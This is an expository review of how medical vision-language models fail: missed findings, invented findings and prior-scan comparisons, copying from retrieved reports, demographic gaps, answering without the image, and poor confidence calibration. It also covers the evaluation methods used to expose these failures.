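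In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) removed the first of these problems by using, for each of seven findings, 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not. They asked models a yes-or-no question about one finding at a time. The table gives the sensitivity of four models for three of the findings (atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung).

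| Finding | MedGemma (4B) | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy of the four models, at 69.8%, but it missed most of the pneumothoraces. It also reported atelectasis in about 68% of the patients who did not have it, so its high sensitivity for atelectasis is weak evidence that it can recognize the condition.

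HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to every pneumothorax question, in fluent responses that named the signs of a collapsed lung and then said they were absent. Higher resolution did not help. In a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models missed all 432, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 19 of the 432 in the original set. Making MedGemma larger helped more, raising its sensitivity from 37.7% to 56.5%.

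Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra medical training, but only Lingshu learned to detect pneumothorax. On the second dataset, it found 86% of pneumothoraces but also gave false alarms for 25% of patients without one, while MedGemma found 47% and gave false alarms for 5%. Hospitals can't assume that a model detects a particular emergency just because it is described as "medical" or has a good average score.

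### Length as a warning sign

In HalluCXR, outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without errors averaged 402. Wang and Li tested length as a predictor of errors using the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen output with an error is longer than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.782 across all the models and up to 0.908 for a single model. A cut-off of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the outputs with errors and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others.

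Much of this link between length and errors comes from mixing the three types of request. Yes-or-no questions produce short answers with fewer errors, and differential diagnoses produce long answers with many. Among the open descriptions alone, the AUC fell to 0.645, a weak signal. A longer description also contains more statements that could be wrong.

A rule that sends only long reports to a radiologist would miss many omissions, because a report that omits a fracture is shorter than one that mentions it. The shortest fifth of outputs, many of them from BiomedCLIP, had an error rate of 59.1%, compared with 34.6% for the next fifth.

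### Letting several models vote

Another way to reduce fabrications is to run several models on the same image and keep only the findings that enough of them mention. The models in HalluCXR often made different mistakes, so voting removed many of the false findings. It also removed true ones:

| Rule for keeping a finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 models mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
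| At least 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Weighted vote | 9.9% | 35.8% |

The weighted vote gives more influence to models whose stated confidence better matches how often they are right. The paper's headline 84.8% reduction in fabrication comes from a different weighted scheme, which has an omission rate of 51.9%. That reduction is measured against the first row, where one model's mistake is enough to put a false finding in the report, rather than against any single model.

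Whether having fewer false findings is worth missing more real ones depends on whether a radiologist also reads every image. If one does, fewer false findings save time, and the radiologist may notice what the system missed. Without that reading, a system that misses half of the abnormalities is dangerous, however few it invents. Running six models also costs about six times as much as running one, although a set of three did almost as well as all six.

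### The "basilar ganglia"

Some errors are hard to capture in a count of findings. The best-known example is in Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, which printed a model-written head CT report that included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. There are no basilar ganglia, but there are basal ganglia, which are structures deep in the brain that help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The report also contradicted itself, because according to its next sentence no infarction was seen.

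The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the term and told Google, whose staff called it a typo. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore criticised the edit in public, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The caption in Corrado and Barral's post now describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription that Med-Gemini learned from its training data and that does not change the meaning. The error in the paper was still uncorrected when The Verge published its article.

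Google's explanation is plausible because radiologists often dictate their reports, speech recognition software can confuse the two words, and a model trained on the results will reproduce the confusion. Google also points out that the model had found a real abnormality that the original radiologist's report left out. But Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, said of the error, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors generally treat a problem in the basilar artery very differently from one in the basal ganglia, and a reader who noticed the odd term would have to guess which structure it referred to.

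It is more worrying that the error went uncorrected for so long. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. They had far more time than a radiologist has to check a draft, and Google had chosen to display this example.

### Comparisons with scans that do not exist

The experiments on MAIRA-2 in the previous section showed that a model trained without earlier scans still writes as if it had seen them. The training reports cause this. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that over 76% of the reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data refer to an earlier examination. A model trained on them learns that words such as "unchanged" are likely whatever images it receives.

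Li, Liu and colleagues also mapped which parts of an X-ray carried the most weight as the model wrote particular words. For "endotracheal", the most weight was on the windpipe, but for "unchanged" and "stable" it was scattered over the background and devices. This fits their explanation. However, they show only a few examples, and no part of a single X-ray could show a change anyway.

Deleting comparisons from the training reports, as Google did for MedGemma 1.5, requires expensive retraining and leaves the model with fewer examples of real change. Steering avoids both problems by altering the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while writing, and leaving its parameters alone. The method of Li, Liu and colleagues works as follows:

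1. They take pairs of reports on the same image, one with references to earlier scans and one without.
2. They run both through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference points roughly in the direction of "comparison language".
3. This direction also contains medical content, because some findings attract comparisons more than others. A language model therefore sorts the findings into groups such as improved, worsened and unchanged. The researchers calculate a main direction for each group, make these directions perpendicular to one another and average them. What the groups share is the habit of comparing, so the medical content should largely cancel out.
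4. While the model writes, they push its activations away from the averaged direction.

If h is an activation vector, v the averaged direction and λ the strength of the push, the new vector is

h′ = ‖h‖ × unit(h/‖h‖ + λv)

where "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. A negative λ suppresses comparisons, and multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the original length, so that later layers receive vectors of the size they expect.

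With λ at −0.3, the method worked fairly well on BiomedGPT, a medical model. A classifier's average estimate that the text referred to an earlier scan fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and the number of sentences with invented comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. Accuracy improved too. The researchers measured it with clinical F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

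F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, averaged over 14 labels, rose from 0.224 to 0.321. When the third step was skipped and the direction was taken from all the differences at once, the comparisons barely decreased and F1 fell to 0.172.

But about three-quarters of the offending sentences remained, and the share of words that signalled a comparison hardly changed. In one published example, the unsteered text included an invented comparison, but it also mentioned an enlarged heart, pacemaker leads and the absence of a pneumothorax. The steered text was a single line about fluid in and around the lungs, which matched the radiologist's short impression better but would have been a poor substitute for the findings section.

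Steering also did not work on every model. It slightly increased the classifier's estimate on a smaller model and had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to LLaVA-Med's design, which puts visual tokens into the prompt, whereas BiomedGPT uses the image again at each layer. If they are right, steering may also fail on MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, which put visual tokens into the prompt too. However, LLaVA-Med made almost no comparisons even without steering, so this test can't show whether the design is the reason.

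### Copying from other patients' reports

A developer can also try to improve a model through retrieval, in which software searches an archive for X-rays that resemble the new one and adds their reports to the prompt as examples. This needs no retraining, which makes it attractive to hospitals with little money.

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 100 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, wrote one report from the image alone, one with the reports of the three most similar X-rays from an archive of 400 examinations of other patients, and one with reports that the researchers chose because they shared none of the patient's findings.

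| Material in the prompt | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.201 | 32% | 80% |
| Image and similar reports | 0.402 | 80% | 74% |
| Image and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% | 78% |

Relevant examples doubled the F1 score, and mismatched ones reduced it to about a fifth of the image-only score. The result with relevant examples (second row) matters more than the one with mismatched examples (third row), since no hospital would deliberately choose mismatched reports. With relevant examples, the share of reports with an unsupported finding also rose from 32% to 80%. In 76% of reports, an unsupported finding also appeared in the retrieved text, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

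The model largely copied from the similar reports included in its prompt. In 95% of its outputs, at least eight consecutive words matched a retrieved report but did not appear in the patient's own. One copied passage gave a specific position near the heart for the tip of a catheter, and another stated that the patient's right breast was absent, but both described other patients.

Healthy patients are especially at risk of invented findings. The search returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 X-rays without a labelled abnormality, probably because it matches images mainly on anatomy and on how the X-ray was taken. Requiring greater similarity would not help. When Idoko and colleagues divided the examinations into quarters by similarity, retrieval introduced an unsupported finding in 80% of examinations in the least similar quarter, 80% in the second, 60% in the third and 84%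 in the most similar.

A better filter would keep only reports whose diagnoses agree with the new image. In a simulation, this cut unsupported findings in the retrieved text from 2.18 to 0.84 per examination and lost none of the useful ones. But the simulation used the correct diagnoses, which a real system doesn't have. When the researchers instead used the report the model wrote from the image alone, the retrieved text covered only 16% of the patient's true findings, down from 60%.

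This was a small pilot using a model with no radiology-specific training, and a larger archive would probably contain better matches. The result is still a concern for hospitals with few radiologists, because they are likely to have small archives and nobody to notice when a report mentions another patient's catheter.

Fan and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off in a model trained for chest X-rays. Adding retrieval alone raised F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.460 to 0.477 but raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. Their complete system, RG-MVR, also weighs the retrieved text against the image and predicts the state of each disease before writing the report. It had a hallucination rate of 39.1% and an F1 of 0.483. On the Dalian examinations, the physicians found invented comparisons in 9 of RG-MVR's 22 reports, compared with 20 for the baseline. However, 20 of RG-MVR's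 22 reports contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement.

### What happens when the model knows the diagnosis

RG-MVR's clinical F1 fell from 0.483 on the American data to 0.071 in Dalian. To find out why, Fan and colleagues replaced its disease predictions with the correct ones from the radiologists' reports and had it write the reports again. F1 rose to 0.462, and the hallucination rate fell from 87.5% (21 of 24 reported findings were false) to 26.3% (5 of 19).

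The improvement suggests that the main difficulty is recognising disease in the image, at least when the images come from an unfamiliar hospital. Given the right diagnoses, the model could mostly put them into words. This would also explain why remedies that act on the wording, such as steering and voting, leave so many errors uncorrected.

The test is partly circular, because the researchers gave the model the same labels they used to score its reports. They describe the result, which comes from 22 patients, as an upper bound. Even with the labels, a quarter of the findings the model reported were false. RadGraph F1, a stricter score that also measures how findings relate to details such as location, stayed at about 0.08. Telling the model that a patient had an effusion did not help it describe the effusion correctly, so errors of side and severity need a separate solution.

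Kale and Bajwa fitted a simple classifier to the activations of the two models that never reported a pneumothorax, and it could partly tell the X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Some of the evidence was therefore present inside the models but did not reach their answers. The comparison of MedGemma with its encoder in the previous section was consistent with this. Better image recognition would remove many errors, but a model also has to use what its encoder detects.

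### Whether some patients are missed more often

The clearest evidence that findings are missed more often in some groups of patients comes from older software that classifies X-rays but does not write reports. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which, among patients who had a finding, these classifiers more often gave a clean result to those who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes.

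In their own study, they look at where racial differences arise. A classifier gives each image a score and reports a finding if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and one group's scores are 0.1 lower than another's, both with and without disease, the classifier separates sick from healthy equally well within each group. But it misses more disease in the lower-scoring group and raises fewer false alarms there.

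Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar in 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. No classifier differed significantly by race in how well it ranked patients, but at the shared threshold, many differed significantly by race in their false alarm rates. At one hospital, 107 classifiers did, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, by a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity.

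Hospitals could therefore consider a separate threshold for each group, which takes much less work than retraining. A lower threshold would detect more disease in the group where the classifier misses it most, but it would also give that group more false alarms, and the software would need data on each patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this remedy. Separate thresholds would be harder to apply to a vision-language model, which has no explicit threshold for each finding.

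There is little direct evidence on models that write reports. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) makes 12 comparisons of the quality of one model's chest X-ray reports by sex, age and race, and finds no statistically significant difference. The paper takes this as a sign of equitable performance, which is too strong a conclusion. The largest gap, between white women (1.13) and non-white women (0.92), is about a fifth of the average score, and a gap of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance if the groups are small. The score also combines every kind of error, so it could hide a difference in missed findings.

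Text about the patient can also bias vision-language models. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that their diagnoses vary with the patient's demographic details even when they receive no image. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, told The Verge that MedGemma identified a rib problem on an X-ray when her question included the patient's age and gender, but called the same X-ray normal when she left them out.

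Common test sets make such differences hard to study. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Fan and colleagues used, about three-quarters of the patients with recorded data were white and about three-quarters were 60 or older. IU X-ray, which researchers often use as a second test set, has no public breakdown by age, sex or race.

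## Whether the answer depends on the image

A vision-language model can give the right answer about a scan without using the scan. In a test, this makes the model seem better at reading images than it is. In a hospital, the same model might keep answering after an upload fails or another patient's image arrives by mistake, and its wording would not reveal the problem.

### How a model can be right without the image

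The wording of a question often reveals the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of medical image questions for such clues. The right option may be noticeably longer than the others or the only one that names a location, or the wrong options may contain words such as "always" that make them implausible. The researchers rewrote the options to remove one clue at a time without changing the right answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they removed the length clue, 4.8 for location and 3.5 for implausible wording. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

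A model that defaults to "yes", as two models in HalluCXR mostly did, also scores well when most of the findings asked about are present. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text-only version of MedGemma answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, but only 46.4% on 1,400 questions where the finding was present in just under half, which is lower than a model would score by always answering "no".

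Large test sets often contain recurring patterns, especially when software generates the questions, and a model trained on one part of a set can learn them. Some questions also come from public websites that the model may have processed in training. Memorised questions do not fully explain correct answers, though. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the Spanish examination for specialist training. The models did at least as well on an exam written after their release as on older ones, although only about one question in eight comes with an image.

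The training objective does little to discourage any of this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the lowest loss a model can reach with the image and without it. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is therefore the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a perfect reading of the image cuts the loss by 0.69 per answer (using natural logarithms). If the question alone makes "yes" 95% likely, it cuts the loss by only 0.20. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to point one out.

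### Descriptions of images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, uses "mirage" to mean a model's confident description of an image it never received. The model invents the whole image rather than fabricating details of a real one.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The researchers sent the models each question with no image and no other instructions. GPT-5 judged the replies and did not count a reply as a mirage if it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to 90–100%.

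Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that other software uses. But detection rates were similar when the prompt included "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital software that adds such a line automatically could therefore cause a model to miss that an image failed to upload.

The images that models imagined also tended to show serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent skin photograph, ECG, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. This result comes from one model, and the prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. When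 the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a missing chest X-ray, however, it wrote a full report, with findings and an impression, describing a normal X-ray.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's accuracy survives without the images:

Mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

One study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six sets of questions, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. That share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual sets, with the medical sets towards the top.

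The mirage score isn't corrected for guessing. If a model scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the images and 50% without them, as expected from guessing, its mirage score is still 62.5%, even though all of its accuracy above chance depends on the images. A high mirage score is more worrying on questions with many options, because guessing contributes less to it.

The researchers took a small language model that cannot process images, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They left out the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat the best multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have memorised the test beforehand, because its base version came out about nine months before ReXVQA. But unlike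 the radiologists, it had trained on questions from the same source. It had learned how ReXVQA's questions and answers go together, which would be useless for reading a new patient's X-ray. Any model can pick up the same patterns, so a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Test designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some of these questions. On all three question sets they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was left out without comment. In one set covering 30 subjects, the model scored lower when asked to guess in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

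They suggest that a model told to guess relies cautiously on obvious clues, while a model that behaves as if it had the image also uses hidden patterns in the test. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reasons, which could have affected the score.

### How B-Clean removes questions

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' way of making an existing test depend more on its images:

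1. Run every model under comparison without the images, and don't tell the models that anything is missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them answers correctly.
3. If a training set is available, train a text-only model on it and on the removed questions, then remove whatever that model gets right as well. This step is optional, and the researchers skipped it.
4. Test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

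The table shows accuracy before and after cleaning. MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine, MicroVQA covers microscopy and MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
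| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Lucky guesses explain part of why B-Clean removed three-quarters of the questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would discard about half of a five-option test even if every question required the image.

The remaining questions are also unusual because their text led every model to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA was below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the new scores only to compare the tested models, not as absolute measures. The models' ranking changed on two of the three sets, but the models that swapped places finished within 2 points of each other.

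### The Japanese radiology board examination

Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, gave eight models 233 questions from Japan's examination for diagnostic radiologists, with and without the images. They did not use the mirage score, but it follows from their counts of correct answers:

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
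|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 168 (72%) | 156 (67%) | 93% |
| o4-mini | 163 (70%) | 151 (65%) | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162 (70%) | 137 (59%) | 85% |
| GPT-4.5 | 155 (67%) | 138 (59%) | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 (61%) | 129 (55%) | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 (55%) | 132 (57%) | 104% |
| GPT-4o | 121 (52%) | 113 (48%) | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 (42%) | 102 (44%) | 105% |

For o3, the calculation is 156 ÷ 168 = 93%. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Every question had five options, and about a tenth required two answers, so random guessing would get about 19% right. Subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses from both of o3's results still leaves 90%.

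The text-only prompt included a warning that the models would receive no images, so these scores reflect guessing. If o3 behaves like GPT-5.1, it would have scored even higher without the warning.

The images brought a statistically significant improvement only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, but the study had just 233 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit for the other models. The best models did use some images. In one published example, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described a brain tumour's faint contrast enhancement and small calcification. But o3 could answer most of the radiology examination from the text alone, so its score is poor evidence of how well it reads scans.

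### Tests a hospital could run

The simplest way to test whether a model's answer depends on the image is to remove the image and repeat the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research did this with questions from two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, which clinicians judged mostly answerable from the text. A hospital could run the same test with its own images, whose questions and reports are unlikely to be in the training data.

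Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image to answer, and also changed the answer options. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy. Guessing would give 20%.

| Answer options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

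Shuffling the answer options did little harm to GPT-5's accuracy when the image was included. Without the image, shuffling lowered accuracy, and removing the original wrong options lowered it to chance. GPT-5 had apparently relied on familiar combinations of options, since shuffling shouldn't affect a model that knows the answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the original questions without images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the safest response to a missing scan, so a hospital should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

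Removing the image can also be a misleading test, because the result depends on the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. With these substitutes, three multimodal models that did respond to real X-rays said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy equalled the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. One of them, Gemma 4, often refused to answer about the cat because there was no chest in the picture.

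Swapping in another patient's X-ray is more informative. Lotfinia and colleagues did this once with an X-ray that left the right answer unchanged and once with one that reversed it. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed.

| Model | Right answer stays the same | Right answer is the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 26% | 48% |
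| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The first three models use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when a new X-ray made those answers wrong. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new X-ray made them wrong, so the changes had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. This gave it a perfect score on 80 X-rays of varying difficulty that all showed the finding, above all three radiologists in the study. Such tests must therefore also include patients without the finding.

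Results from covering part of the image are harder to interpret, because the rest of an X-ray often contains evidence too. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, these three models changed 18–34% of their correct answers. Two radiologists who read a smaller set of the masked images changed 38% and 13% of theirs.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with new ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers. But 51.7% is well above chance, so GPT-5 often did change its answer when the image changed, and some of the new images may have been harder to read.

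Removing or swapping an image can change a model's answers without much effect on its accuracy. In the Spanish study, MedGemma scored 62.6% on 171 image questions with the right image, 64.9% with no image and 63.2% with an image from another question. Gemma 3's scores also varied little. Yet 13–20% of the two models' answers changed, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out. A hospital should therefore count changed answers as well as correct ones.

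In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added increasing noise or blur to images from cases that MedGemma had confidently answered correctly. When its performance had fallen to what always giving the same answer would achieve, MedGemma still chose an answer over "I don't know" in 16–100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

### Newer models

Newer models have shown the same weakness, though not on every test. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on scientific rather than medical questions without the images. Only 9.2% of 31,248 responses across 28 runs pointed out that necessary images were missing.

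A larger model does not necessarily depend more on the image. *PathoJev* (2026) presents two pathology models and tests them on PathVQA. Without the images, the smaller model's score fell from 94.6% to 62.1%, while the larger model's fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%. The larger model probably got more out of the text, so the images added less.

Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models*, removed the clinical context from 208 medical school questions. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly three times in a row. ChatGPT-5.1 did so on 75.5% of the questions and Grok 4 on 34.6%. They did not test the models without images, but because the questions contained so little text, ChatGPT-5.1's result is good evidence that it can read many teaching images.

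Developers can also train models to notice a missing image. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question separately with its proper image, a blank image and two wrong images, and taught them to decline in the last three cases. The mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Across four training runs, one model also refused 3.5–25% of questions with valid images.

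### From multiple choice to written reports

Some of these shortcuts disappear when a model writes a report, because there are no options to compare and no question naming a finding. The model can still fall back on common diseases and stock phrases, and a standard normal report is right for many patients. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) therefore compares report-writing models with baselines that never use the image, such as giving every patient the same normal report. A model's report score is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

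A model that answers questions about medical images better does not necessarily write better reports. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 7 to 17 points on five sets of medical image questions. But on an automatic measure of how closely chest X-ray reports match radiologists' reports (higher is better), GPT-5 scored 0.628, GPT-4o 0.670, and MedVersa, a specialised model, 1.103.

Written explanations seem to depend on the image more than multiple-choice answers do. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced images with blanks, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 72% to 55%, while the score for its written reasoning fell by about two-fifths, from 70.5 to 41.0. A mirage score from a multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how much of a written report's quality would remain without the image.

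The few direct tests on reports give mixed results. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) compares reports that its model, CheXLoc, and other models wrote from real and blank X-rays. With blank images, scores on the same kind of automatic metric fell by 0.434 points for CheXLoc and by 0.019 to 0.235 for the others, so at least one model scored almost as well without an X-ray. MAIRA-2, MedGemma and CheXagent all reported no abnormal findings when given a blank image. The paper describes this as reasonable because a blank image shows no disease. In a hospital, though, a failed upload would then produce a normal report for a patient whose X-ray nobody had read. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) describes a related failure in an older system, RGRG, which detected ten regions of the body in a completely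 black image and used all ten to write its report.

Written text in the prompt can also make a model rely less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) swapped the X-rays in 3,199 cases and measured how often MedGemma's answers to questions about them changed. The answers changed 20.9% of the time when the model had only the image, and 4.3% when it also had the radiologist's report. Most of the replacement X-rays came from the same patients as the originals, so many answers should have stayed the same. But the lower rate with the report suggests that a model relies much less on the image when it has a written report. MAIRA-2 receives the patient's previous report whenever one exists, so a hospital should run the swap test both with and without that report in the prompt.

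## Confidence, repeatability and handing cases to a human

A model can be useful even if it is wrong about some scans, as long as someone can pick out its wrong answers before a doctor acts on them. The simplest way to try this is to ask the model to rate its confidence, accept the high-confidence answers and send the other cases to a radiologist. A model that reports lower confidence when it is wrong can be safer in this role than a more accurate model that always reports high confidence.

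### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Suppose that two invented models read the same 100 scans. Model A is right about 80 of them and states a confidence of 95% every time. Model B is right about only 75, but its confidence varies:

| Model B's stated confidence | Scans | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 20% | 15 | 3 | 12 |

If the hospital acts on every answer, model A makes 20 errors and model B makes 25. If the hospital accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 60%, model B makes 13 errors and a radiologist reads the other 15 scans. With a threshold of 95%, model B makes 3 errors and the radiologist reads 40 scans. Neither threshold helps with model A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

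Abstention means declining to answer so that the case goes to a human. Two measures describe the result:

- Coverage = answers accepted ÷ all cases
- Selective risk = wrong answers accepted ÷ answers accepted

At the 95% threshold, model B has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%.

### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

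ECE = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, aₖ is the share of the group's answers that are right and cₖ is the group's average confidence. Model B has an ECE of 0 because its accuracy equals its average confidence in every group (57 of 60 is 95%, 15 of 25 is 60% and 3 of 15 is 20%). Model A's ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. If software changed all of model A's confidence values to 80%, its ECE would also be 0, but those values still wouldn't show which 20 answers were wrong. Studies therefore also report the AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.5 (chance) for model A and 0.86 for model B.

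Real models tend to resemble model A. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open general-purpose models on questions about radiology images. It estimated each model's confidence from how much its 20 answers to each question agreed. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight models, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no better calibrated, and no prompt wording helped consistently.

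Recalibration uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence values into more realistic ones. For open-ended questions where medium-sized models stated their own confidence, it cut the average ECE from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUC did not change, because the curve keeps the answers ranked in the same order of confidence. When Byun and colleagues added a separate signal of whether an answer was grounded in the image, the AUC rose by an average of 5 points.

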